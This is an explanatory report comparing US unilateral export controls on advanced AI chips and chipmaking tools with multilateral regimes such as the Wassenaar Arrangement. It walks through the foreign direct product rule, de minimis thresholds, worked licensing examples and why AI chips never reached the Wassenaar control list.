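# Unilateral US chip export controls and multilateral export regimes: which produces lasting compliance

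## What are the two ways to control chip exports across borders?

An export control is a government rule on which goods, software and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to keep China from acquiring the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. Firms in other countries also supply both, so a ban that covered only exports from the United States would leave Chinese buyers free to buy from those firms.

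A government can extend an export control abroad in two ways. It can write its own rule and claim authority over foreign goods that contain or depend on its technology, or it can persuade other governments to agree on a common list, which each then enforces under its own law. For AI chips, the United States has mostly written its own rules. In early December 2026, Congress was deciding whether to give allied governments a deadline to match the American controls on chipmaking tools.

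### Licenses, lists, users and uses

The United States controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

An export license is a government's permission for a particular sale, often with conditions. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) shows how much a license requirement can affect a company's finances. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA, the leading American designer of AI chips, that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. In August the government granted some licenses, and NVIDIA earned about $60 million under them. In February 2026 the government granted a license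 for small quantities of a stronger chip, the H200, on condition that each one first be inspected in the United States, which exposes it to a 25% import tariff.

A control list describes, in technical terms, the products that may need an export license. The US list is the Commerce Control List. Its thresholds for AI chips are based on measures such as total processing performance and performance density, so a designer can sometimes stay below them by making a slightly weaker chip. NVIDIA did this with the H800, which it could sell in China without a license until BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023.

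An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. BIS requires a license to sell specified goods to foreign parties on its Entity List. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and AI chips, is on the list, so selling it an ordinary American memory chip requires a license, even though another Chinese phone maker could buy the same chip freely.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* require a license for any item under the EAR, listed or not, if the seller knows that a plant making advanced chips in China will use it to develop or produce chips. An American air filter would count. (In October 2022 "advanced" meant logic chips at 16 nanometers or below, plus certain memory chips. BIS changed the definition in December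 2024 and again a month later.)

There is also a control on services, which is easy to overlook. As CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains, American citizens and companies have needed a license since October 2022 to support advanced chip production in China, even if every product involved is foreign. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

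BIS generally reviews end-use license applications for Chinese-owned plants with a presumption of denial. But it decides case by case when a foreign-made product outside the license requirement does the same job as the American one. This exception makes sense because refusing a sale achieves little if a foreign rival will make it instead. When foreign suppliers replace what a controlled supplier may no longer sell, the practice is called backfilling, and the chip industry offers many opportunities for it.

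### One chip, several countries

NVIDIA designs chips but owns no factories to make them. Its engineers need design software, which comes almost entirely from American firms. NVIDIA sends the finished design to a fabrication plant, or fab, usually one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), though it also uses Samsung. The fab builds the chip in layers on a disk of silicon. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, print a pattern on it with light (lithography) and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed.

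Each of those machines has its own small set of makers. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, gives their market shares on industry data from around 2021:

| Input | Main suppliers and share |
|---|---|
| Design software | American firms, 96% |
| Plasma deposition tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 91% |
| Tools that coat wafers for advanced lithography | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 96% |
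| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, one generation older | ASML, 91%; Nikon (Japan), 9% |
| Dry etching of conducting layers | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 84%; Hitachi and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 16% |
| Dry etching of insulating layers | Tokyo Electron, 60%; Lam Research, 36% |

The shares have probably changed since then, but the pattern remains. In June 2026 the Netherlands still had the world's only supplier of leading-edge lithography machines, according to ChipNL CC, a Dutch support center for the chip industry. TSMC (2025) gave awards to its best suppliers, including ASML, three American toolmakers (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research) and many Japanese firms, among them Screen, Kokusai Electric and Canon.

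The processor also needs memory beside it, which NVIDIA buys from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. Other contractors, mostly in Asia, then package, assemble and test the product. NVIDIA has begun making chips with TSMC in Arizona, but a fab there needs Dutch scanners and Japanese coating tools as much as a fab in Taiwan does.

Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the American share of all chipmaking tools at 47%, Japan's at 26% and the European Union's at 18%. The United States has only 10% of the world's wafer fabrication. One type of fab also cannot easily replace another. The OECD, the research and policy organization of mostly rich countries, notes that a plant optimized for power chips cannot make advanced logic or memory chips.

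Every step is necessary to make a chip, but only for a few products could one of these countries cut China off by itself. The Dutch government could keep new EUV machines out of China on its own, but it could not stop China from buying an immersion DUV scanner from Nikon or finished chips that a Taiwanese fab had printed on EUV machines it already owned. Lin notes wide reports that DUV equipment, though older, enabled the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to develop the seven-nanometer chips in Huawei's phones. Similarly, Washington can forbid Lam Research to sell etching machines, but Tokyo Electron makes them too. The 96% American share of design software seems to give Washington more leverage, but Lin observes that software is easier to transfer and use than physical equipment, so control over chip design may be difficult to keep.

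American officials knew this from the start. After the October 2022 rules, one told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don’t join us" (quoted by CSIS).

### Who decides, and where the rule applies

A unilateral control is one that a state adopts without the agreement of other states. It can also be extraterritorial, meaning that it applies to goods or conduct in another state's territory. If BIS requires a license to ship an American-made etcher from California, that control is unilateral but not extraterritorial.

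The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) is unilateral and extraterritorial. BIS wrote it alone, and it applies the EAR to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment. Washington uses it to claim authority over a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, or a machine that has never been in the United States.

A consensus regime is a group of states that changes its common control list only if no member objects. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the consensus regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. It has 42 members, including Russia. Each member enforces the list under its own national law, though no treaty requires it to.

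Plurilateral controls fall between those two. Like-minded states adopt them in parallel, outside any consensus regime. One example is the deal on chipmaking tools that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly struck in January 2023.

*Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), written for the Congressional Research Service, shows that since the 1990s specialists have narrowed the word "multilateral" to regimes with open and varied membership, like Wassenaar. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the Western allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, was not multilateral in this sense, despite its name, because its membership was closed and it targeted a particular group of countries. People who now propose a new CoCom call their proposals plurilateral.

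Casey gives two reasons for a government to coordinate its export controls with other countries. Coordination makes controls more effective, because partners can close off alternative suppliers and stop buyers from re-exporting controlled goods. It also reduces the economic cost, since a control that binds only American exporters sends business to their competitors and may push customers to develop substitutes. People assert this cost with more confidence than the evidence supports. A 2007 Defense Department report found that strict controls had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build their own space industries, but other analysts dispute the finding. Casey also found few empirical studies of what export controls cost the economy as a whole.

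### What counts as durable compliance

Durable compliance is observance of a control that lasts as governments, prices and technology change. It needs separate judgments for allied governments and for companies, because the two can come apart. A government can put a control on its books and never check a shipment. A company can follow American rules that its own government has declined to copy. There are three tests:

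1. Does the government adopt the control and enforce it?
2. Does the company obey it in practice?
3. Do both go on doing so when policy or profit changes?

CSIS separates governments' legal authority, enforcement capacity and willingness to act. It finds that US allies mostly have no equivalent of the FDPR or the Entity List, but that they can generally add advanced chips and chipmaking tools to their national control lists without waiting for a multilateral regime to act. So a gap in an ally's law rarely fully explains why it has no such controls.

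Companies can comply with export controls that still fail to achieve their purpose. BIS had set its limits too loosely, so after October 2022 NVIDIA could follow the rules and still sell China slightly weaker chips, which BIS later judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of those chips, the H800, to train its R1 model, whose release in early 2025 shook the American stock market.

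A collapse in chip sales to China is weak evidence that American controls are holding, because Beijing may have caused part of the drop. NVIDIA reported in February 2026 that it had earned nothing yet from its H200 license and did not know whether China would let the chips in. It also reported that the Chinese government had been discouraging customers from buying its data center products.

Persistence is the hardest test to apply because the United States has also changed its own rules. It restricted exports of the H20 chip in April 2025, then licensed them in August. It published a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips in January 2025, then announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. An ally that copied each step would have had to reverse itself on both policies, so a gap between allied and American rules does not always mean that the ally changed its rules.

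### Finished chips and the tools that make them

The October 2022 rules covered both advanced chips and chipmaking tools. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security put them in separate rules (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The evidence on compliance should also be assessed separately for chips and tools.

The most important firm in finished AI chips, NVIDIA, is American and subject to US law whatever the Dutch or Japanese governments decide. The record on chip controls is therefore largely about how NVIDIA, its distributors and their customers behave. The chips are also small and numerous, and they pass through many hands. Several of the indispensable firms in chipmaking tools are Dutch or Japanese, so the record on tool controls is much more about what those governments will agree to. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and cost around $150 million when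 Lin wrote. Very few companies can buy one, and it would be hard to resell one quietly.

The two kinds of control also lose force differently. A ban on chips weakens as Chinese designers such as Huawei improve, and NVIDIA argues that its exclusion from the market has helped them do so. How well a ban on tools holds up depends on the machine. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* finds that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese toolmakers made notable gains in polishing, deposition, and dry etching and cleaning, while lithography remained a critical constraint. An embargo on etchers can therefore fail even if every allied government enforces it, because Chinese toolmakers may supply replacements. For the most advanced lithography scanners, ASML is still the only supplier.

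## How does the foreign direct product rule reach a chip made abroad?

The United States claims authority over foreign-made chips and machines under section 734.9 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. What is commonly called the foreign direct product rule was, by late 2026, about a dozen rules in this section, each for a different kind of product or buyer. *Out of Control*, Teter's 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, describes their shared structure in terms of output, input and end user. The output is the foreign product, the input is the American technology, software or plant equipment used to make it, and the end-user condition covers where the product is going, who will get it or what they will do with it. A product is covered only if it meets all the conditions of at least one rule.

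A product that meets the rule's conditions is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. Whether anyone needs a license depends on other parts of the regulations, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The difference matters for Dutch and Japanese machines because BIS claims jurisdiction over many of them without requiring a license.

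### Direct products, plants and parts

In the EAR, "technology" means information, such as blueprints, process recipes and repair manuals. A direct product is anything made directly by using technology or software. If a Korean firm builds a pump from American blueprints, the pump is a direct product of American technology, even if all its parts are Korean.

Chips usually meet the input condition through the factory instead. A foreign product qualifies if the plant that makes it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of American technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment that is essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. For example, Lam Research might design an etching machine in California and sell it to a fab in Taiwan. The machine is a direct product of American technology, and it is a major component because the fab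 needs it to make chips, so every wafer that passes through it meets the input condition. It doesn't matter where Lam assembled the machine, because for chips the regulation covers such equipment "whether made in the United States or a foreign country".

Teter calls this a "contamination" principle. The rule sets no minimum amount of American input, so one qualifying machine among the hundreds in a modern fab is enough. The input also doesn't have to be sensitive. Each version of the rule lists the technology and software that count, and the lists for chips include entries such as 3E991, which covers know-how that American companies may send to most of the world without a license.

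The de minimis rule is the other way the EAR cover foreign-made goods, and it depends on the value of a product's contents, not on how the product was made. A foreign-made good falls under the EAR if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% if the good is going to one of a few embargoed countries such as Iran, a group that doesn't include China. Suppose a Dutch machine bound for China sells for $60 million. If it contains $12 million of controlled American parts, the share is 20% and the machine stays outside the EAR. If it contains $18 million, the share is 30% and BIS has jurisdiction. The exporter is responsible for calculating the share.

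A toolmaker can escape the ordinary de minimis rule by replacing enough American parts with foreign ones. This does not help TSMC, whose chips may contain no American parts but still depend on American machines at many steps. BIS has also set the de minimis share at zero for some goods, so qualifying content of any value counts.

### How Washington loosened the conditions

| Version | Products covered | Destination, buyer or use | What Washington loosened |
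|---|---|---|---|
| National security (1959) | Goods under national security controls | Listed countries | – |
| Footnote 1 (2020) | Any | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Product and American input |
| Advanced computing (October 2022) | AI chips, and computers containing them | China at first, now anywhere | Buyer |
| Supercomputer (October 2022) | Any | Supercomputers in China | Product and buyer |
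| Footnote 4 (October 2022) | Any | More listed Chinese organizations | Number of buyers |
| Chipmaking tools (December 2024) | Specified advanced tools | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | American input |
| Footnote 5 (December 2024) | Other chipmaking tools and their parts | Listed Chinese chip plants | American input |

Teter dates the first version to 1959 and describes it as a Cold War measure against military goods made in foreign factories. The current national security rule applies only when three conditions are met. The United States must control the product for national security reasons. The American input must be technology or software so sensitive that the foreign recipient must give a written assurance before receiving it. The destination must belong to one of a few country groups, which include China. The government later wrote similar rules for military goods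 and satellites, and Teter says none of these rules caused much controversy before 2019.

The Huawei rule dropped the condition on the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached footnote 1 to Huawei's entries on the Entity List, and the associated license requirement dates from August 2020, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. From then on, the rule could cover any foreign-made item, even a half-finished silicon wafer. BIS also expanded the American technology and software that could trigger the rule to a long list covering electronics, computing and telecommunications, much of it only lightly controlled. The rule applies only if the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the sale in any role, or that the item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders. The destination country no longer matters, so the rule covers a sale to a listed Huawei subsidiary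 in Europe as well as one to Shenzhen. TSMC, which had been making Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying the company.

Teter shows how broad this is with a Sony PlayStation and a five-year-old Apple laptop, which threaten nobody's security. The product condition would not exclude them, but each would also have to meet the input condition, and it is unclear whether a console from an assembly line with no listed American equipment would do so.

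In February 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) moved the foreign direct product rules into one section, 734.9, from a general prohibition and a footnote to the Entity List. Three weeks later, BIS announced versions for Russia and Belarus, less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. The new versions included a rule that covered whole countries, whereas the Huawei rule had covered one company and its affiliates.

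BIS used both models against China in October 2022. The advanced computing rule follows the country-wide model. It restored a condition on the product, which must be an AI chip above set performance thresholds or a computer or component containing one, but did not require the buyer to be on any list. The destination was originally China, but BIS has since expanded it to "any location worldwide". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this scope when it formally withdrew most of its worldwide licensing rule in November 2026. In December 2024 BIS also added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, so the rule can now apply to South Korean memory as well as Taiwanese logic chips.

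Footnote 4 followed the Huawei model. BIS applied it to Chinese organizations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, and added encryption technology to the inputs that trigger the rule. The supercomputer rule depends on how an item will be used, not on what it is or who buys it. The seller must know that the item will help to design, build, run or repair a supercomputer in China or Macau, or will go into a part for one. An ordinary foreign-made memory chip can therefore be covered in one Chinese computer but not in another.

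### Why one chip inside a machine is enough

After 2022, BIS found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying chipmaking tools from outside the United States. The existing rules covered those tools poorly. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker may design a machine with its own know-how and assemble it in a plant where little of the essential equipment is American. That machine is neither a direct product of American technology nor made in a plant that is itself a direct product of American technology.

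The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) loosened the input condition to cover this case. A tool now also qualifies if it contains something made in a plant with American equipment. Every modern chipmaking tool contains chips, which control its motors, sensors and power supplies. Suppose a fab in Taiwan etches a controller chip on a Lam Research machine, and a Japanese company puts that chip on a circuit board in a coating tool. The coating tool meets the condition because it contains a chip made with an etcher produced with American technology.

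Few toolmakers could trace all their chips back to the machines that made them, and BIS does not expect them to. It concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in the world's fabs that a company may presume any chip was made with at least one of them. Its compliance guidance lists this as Red Flag 26, a warning sign that a seller has to resolve before going ahead with a sale. In principle, a toolmaker can rebut the presumption by showing that none of the chips in its machine passed through qualifying equipment at any stage of production, including assembly, testing and packaging. It is hard to see how a company could show this for a machine with thousands of chips from dozens of suppliers.

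The new condition applies only to chips made outside the United States, and one US-made controller chip is worth far too little to push an expensive machine over the 25% de minimis threshold. A toolmaker could therefore have avoided the rule by buying American chips. To close this gap, BIS set the de minimis share for the same tools at zero if they contain a US-origin chip of a listed type and are going to the destinations or buyers that the new rules cover.

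BIS presents this as a modest step. It already restricted sales of such tools from the United States to advanced Chinese fabs, and it reasoned that the same restrictions should apply to foreign tools that could not exist without American technology. The argument is strongest for a machine built from American designs. It is weaker when the machine's only link to American technology is a commodity chip whose function has nothing to do with lithography or etching. Such a machine depends on American technology only because the whole chip industry uses American equipment, and cars and washing machines depend on it for the same reason.

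The product condition excludes cars and washing machines. Teter groups footnote 5 with footnotes 1 and 4 as rules that apply whatever the end product is, but the text of footnote 5 covers only chipmaking equipment and its parts. The chipmaking-tools rule covers fewer products than footnote 5, only the more advanced tools, but it applies to any buyer in China, listed or not.

BIS has gone on loosening the conditions on buyers. By April 2026 the footnote 5 rule also applied to unlisted plants in China that make advanced logic or memory chips. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List versions to any foreign company in which listed companies hold at least half the shares. Teter estimates that this would add tens of thousands of companies. BIS suspended the extension that November as part of a bargain with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion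 of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. (Teter thinks the Entity List versions have already grown broad enough that they probably violate international law.)

In January 2025 BIS wrote a version of the rule for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It treated the AI chips in a foreign data center as the plant and the trained weights as the plant's product. BIS never enforced this version. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the agency removed it in November 2026.

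### An AI accelerator from Taiwan

Suppose a company in Israel designs an AI accelerator for data centers. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, the memory comes from South Korea, and an internet company in Shanghai orders several thousand.

1. The accelerator has never been in the United States and is not of US origin, so neither its location nor its origin brings it under the EAR.

2. It contains almost no American parts, which leaves it far below the 25% de minimis threshold.

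3. The next condition is the product. If the chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the Commerce Control List, the advanced computing rule can apply to it. Had the designer kept it below the thresholds, that rule would not cover it, although the Huawei, footnote 4 or supercomputer rules still might, depending on the customer.

4. Then comes the American input. The Israeli engineers almost certainly used American design software. The design is a direct product of that software. Lawyers could argue about whether the physical chip is one too, but they do not need to settle the point. TSMC's fab contains American deposition and etching machines, and each of them is a major component.

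5. The destination can be anywhere in the world, provided that the seller knows it or has reason to know it. BIS therefore has jurisdiction over the accelerator.

6. AI chips bound for China need a license. The buyer could not avoid this by taking delivery in another country, because since November 2023 the requirement has followed companies with headquarters in China wherever they are, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* explains.

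7. BIS would probably refuse the license. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) finds that a presumption of denial still applies in most circumstances.

The main exception to that presumption covers only exports from the United States. In January 2026 BIS eased its review of such exports for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires an independent laboratory in the United States to check every shipment before export, and limits sales to China to half of what the company sells of the same product to American customers. To qualify, the Israeli company would have to send its chips through the United States instead of shipping them straight from Taiwan to Shanghai.

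A foundry such as TSMC may not know exactly what a customer's chip is for. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025) made foundries and chip-packaging companies responsible for finding out. When a foundry or packaging company exports certain advanced logic chips, BIS presumes they are AI chips for data centers. BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on whether BIS has approved the chip's designer, whether it has approved the packaging company, or whether the designer meets the criteria for an "authorized" designer.

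In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options. According to Holland & Knight, a foundry now needs a license to transfer certain AI chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. It adds that a company headquartered in Israel cannot be authorized. Unless BIS has individually approved the Israeli designer, TSMC may need a US license even to deliver the chips to it, before they go to the customer in Shanghai.

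### A Dutch scanner for a listed Chinese plant

Suppose ASML builds an immersion DUV scanner in the Netherlands for a Chinese chip plant that BIS has put on the Entity List with a footnote 5 designation. The scanner is one of the less precise immersion models, which BIS has classified under 3B993 since December 2024. Controlled American parts make up 15% of its value.

The ordinary de minimis rule does not apply, because the scanner's 15% US content is below the 25% threshold. BIS also has a zero threshold for this class of scanner when it will be used to make advanced chips, but that threshold does not apply if the country it is first exported from has the machine on its own control list. The Netherlands listed it on September 9, 2024, and Japan had done so in July 2023. Another zero threshold, introduced in December 2024, is harder to avoid because it gives BIS jurisdiction if the scanner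 contains even one US-origin chip of a listed type.

Suppose ASML removes every American chip from a scanner and sells it to a buyer on the list. The scanner is subject to the EAR anyway. The footnote 5 rule covers 3B993 machines, so the product condition holds. ASML could argue that the scanner is the product of Dutch know-how and that no American machine is essential to its assembly plant. Both arguments might be correct, but they would not help, because the scanner still contains foreign chips, and Red Flag 26 presumes that American equipment helped to make them.

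ASML nevertheless needs no American license to ship the scanner, because BIS generally exempts exports from a list of allied countries, including the Netherlands, whose governments it considers able to control the machines on their own. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export the scanner.

The exemption depends on who ships the machine and from where. ASML would need an American license to send the same scanner from a warehouse in a country outside Country Group A:5, BIS's group of close partners. A Chinese-owned dealer would need one to ship it from anywhere abroad, even the Netherlands. An ASML subsidiary in China would also need one to move a scanner from its original customer to the listed plant, because a change of user within China counts as a transfer. It would not need a license to move a new scanner from a Chinese warehouse to the plant that ordered it, since neither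 the user nor the use would change.

For machines that allies make and ship themselves, then, BIS holds the rule in reserve. The exemption is part of BIS's own regulations, so BIS can rewrite it. It can also act against one company at a time, because Section 734.9 allows its officials to notify a company that a particular foreign product is subject to the EAR and which license requirements apply. They can give this notice orally if a written one follows within two working days.

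### What the rule needs to work

The presumption about chips is a factual claim that could stop being true. To leave the rule's scope, a fab would have to remove every essential machine derived from the listed American technology or software, including its testers. No maker of leading-edge chips can do that while American firms dominate plasma deposition.

Many of the chips inside a chipmaking tool are ordinary controllers and power chips, which fabs can make on older and simpler equipment. American toolmakers are strong mainly in deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers have gained ground. If a fab can make controller chips without American equipment, a toolmaker that buys only from such fabs could rebut Red Flag 26. BIS's widest claim over foreign tools rests on these chips, so it may also be one of the easier claims to escape. Doing so would take years, and a toolmaker would have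 to be motivated enough to requalify thousands of parts.

The rule can also cover more than anyone can enforce. Chinese fabs bought many American machines before the controls. A chip that SMIC makes for Huawei on one of those machines meets the conditions of the Huawei rule, just as a chip from TSMC would. But BIS has far less leverage over SMIC, which is on the Entity List, than over a company that still expects to buy American machines, parts and service.

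The other requirement is detecting violations. A shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai doesn't pass through American customs, and most versions of the rule apply only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, where the goods are going. BIS officials may investigate abroad, check buyers before granting a license and verify afterwards that the goods arrived. But the regulations direct them to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, so in practice they need the host government's cooperation.

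BIS therefore relies heavily on the sellers. Red Flag 26 was one of eight that it added in December 2024, and the others suggest what kinds of evasion it expects. One concerns a distributor with no factory that orders a machine suppliers normally customize for the user. Another concerns a new customer whose senior engineers also work for a company on the Entity List, especially if the customer wants what the supplier used to sell to that company. A third covers a fab that makes only older chips but orders equipment for advanced ones. A fab may also be next to an advanced fab and physically connected to it, in which case BIS treats the two buildings as one until the exporter can show otherwise.

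BIS has also drafted a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell customers that an item would fall under the rule in a future sale. This helps distributors later in the supply chain, who cannot tell by looking at a chip which machines made it. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not treat it as sufficient due diligence.

These measures work on companies that want to comply, but do little about sellers who prefer not to know whether they are breaking the rules, in countries whose governments do not check. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens import restrictions and further license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion of its new rules, and placement on the Entity List for foreign companies that take part in it. Taiwan is moving toward enforcing similar controls itself. Its economics ministry plans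 to align Taiwanese regulations with the FDPR under a trade agreement with the United States (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*).

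## Why did AI chips never reach the Wassenaar control list?

BIS would have less to enforce abroad if foreign governments controlled the same chips under their own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement's common list is meant to create that overlap. It includes tanks, lasers, encryption and some chipmaking tools, but it has no entry based on how well a chip runs AI.

The founders designed the regime when Russia looked like a partner. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it because they no longer thought an East-West focus was the right basis for export controls. Russia joined the talks on a successor in September 1995 and became one of the 33 founding members. Consensus was hard to reach even then. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke off with some issues unresolved, and the founders did not settle them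 until July.

### From a proposal to a law

*Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes the procedure for changing the Wassenaar control list as it worked around 2012. Only member states could propose a change, though the idea could come from a defense ministry, a licensing officer or a company. Under that procedure, an American proposal to add AI chips would have needed thirteen parts, including the exact wording, a technical justification, and answers on whether non-members already sold the chips and whether governments could control them in practice.

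1. In early March the delegation uploads its proposal to a secure information system, which gives other governments about three months to work out a position.

2. In June the Experts Group, the members' technical committee, holds its first meeting of the year. It sorts the proposals, of which there are about 60 in an average year, and sets up working groups. Other members may offer counter-proposals. The discussions often take six weeks of the year.

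3. The plenary, at which all 42 members sit, usually meets in December. It adopts a change only if nobody objects.

4. Each member writes the change into its own law.

The last step, writing the agreed list into law, can take most of a year. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) covers the update that brought the December 2024 Wassenaar list into European Union law in November 2025. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the next update took effect on November 20, 2026. A proposal filed in March 2024 that no member resisted would therefore have become European law in November 2025, about 20 months later. When members resist, adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

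The drafting rules also limit what members can propose, by calling for measurable thresholds and discouraging "subjective" controls, which treat an item differently depending on its use. BIS could have proposed its numerical performance limits for AI chips, but could not easily have proposed the Entity List or its end-use controls. Members can also attach an expiry date to an entry when they are unsure of the wording, which would suit a chip threshold that is likely to be out of date in two years.

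### What members do not owe each other

The regime's founding text, the Initial Elements, leaves every licensing decision to the government concerned, whereas under CoCom one member could block another's sale. If Germany refuses to let a company sell a listed machine to a Chinese buyer, Italy may still approve a sale of the same machine to that buyer. Italy has to tell the other members about its approval within 60 days if the machine is on one of two shorter lists of especially sensitive items. For everything else on the dual-use list, members only report their refusals in bulk, twice a year.

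These reports are confidential and cover only sales to non-members, so members have to report refused sales to China but not to Russia.

Because the regime is not based on a treaty, it has no formal way to make members comply with the list, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Russia and Ukraine did not fully accept the list as a commitment. In a footnote to the founding text, still there in 2015, they described it as a "reference list" to help them choose what to control. France was also in the footnote until 2009, when it asked to be removed.

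Listing an item therefore restricts its export less than it might seem to. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the American chipmakers' trade group, most allied governments require a license for listed goods but generally grant it unless something suggests that the buyer will divert the item to a weapons program, a military user or a country under sanctions. They refuse only a small fraction of applications, including those for China. If AI chips had been on the list in 2022, a Chinese internet company ordering them from an allied country would probably have faced paperwork and some delay, whereas BIS wanted a presumption of denial.

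### What the list covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), the first edition after the US rules of October 2022, covers chips and chipmaking tools in Category 3 and computers in Category 4.

Most of the list's chip entries concern properties that matter for weapons and spacecraft, such as resistance to radiation or extreme temperatures. An old entry covers "neural network integrated circuits" with no performance threshold, but governments have not applied it to general-purpose processors such as NVIDIA's, which the company sold to China without a license until 2022.

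The performance threshold in the computer entry measures arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for precise simulations but AI hardly uses. The speed is multiplied by a weight of at most 0.9, and the limit in recent editions is 70 trillion weighted operations per second. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The American measure, total processing performance, accounts for these shorter numbers by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. In October 2023 BIS set its main limit at 4,800, with a lower limit of 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area.

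NVIDIA's H100 scores very differently on the two measures. It performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its American score is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. On 64-bit numbers it performs at most 67 trillion, so its Wassenaar score is no more than about 60, under the limit of 70. A server with eight H100s could exceed that limit, so the list does cover some AI hardware, more or less by accident. A designer could stay under the Wassenaar limit by leaving out most of the 64-bit circuits, with little effect on model training.

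The list goes further on lithography. It covers any scanner whose light has a wavelength below 193 nanometers, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5. It also covers scanners that can print features of 45 nanometers or less, according to this formula:

smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. ASML's best immersion DUV scanners use 193-nanometer light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a calculated pattern size of 50 nanometers. The entry therefore doesn't cover them, although chipmakers can print much finer patterns with them by exposing each layer several times. This is why the Dutch government, which already had a multilateral basis for licensing EUV machines, had to write a national control for immersion DUV.

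### Washington did not wait

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first AI-chip rules on October 7, 2022. Wassenaar's plenary that year, the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, opened on November 30, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Members would normally have filed proposals for that meeting in March. If BIS had started the Wassenaar process in October instead of publishing its rules, members could not have agreed before the end of 2023, and European governments would have needed most of 2024 to put the change into law.

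The United States published its chip controls first and asked other countries for support afterwards. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, written in late 2022, reports that BIS intended to propose the same controls directly to other countries that make chips, tools and materials. Some of those countries, such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, are not members of Wassenaar.

Whether the United States ever proposed its AI-chip thresholds in Vienna is not publicly known, because the members keep their deliberations secret. (The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does oblige the government to propose some controls to the regimes, but only for technologies it has formally identified as emerging or foundational. BIS can also act under broader powers in the same law.)

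A Wassenaar member had probably proposed an AI-chip threshold by 2025, though the evidence is indirect. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, finds that a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed within Wassenaar. The EU's additions that year included chips with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more. If that threshold came from a Wassenaar proposal, the proposal did not simply copy the American threshold, since 6,000 is well above the 4,800 that BIS had chosen.

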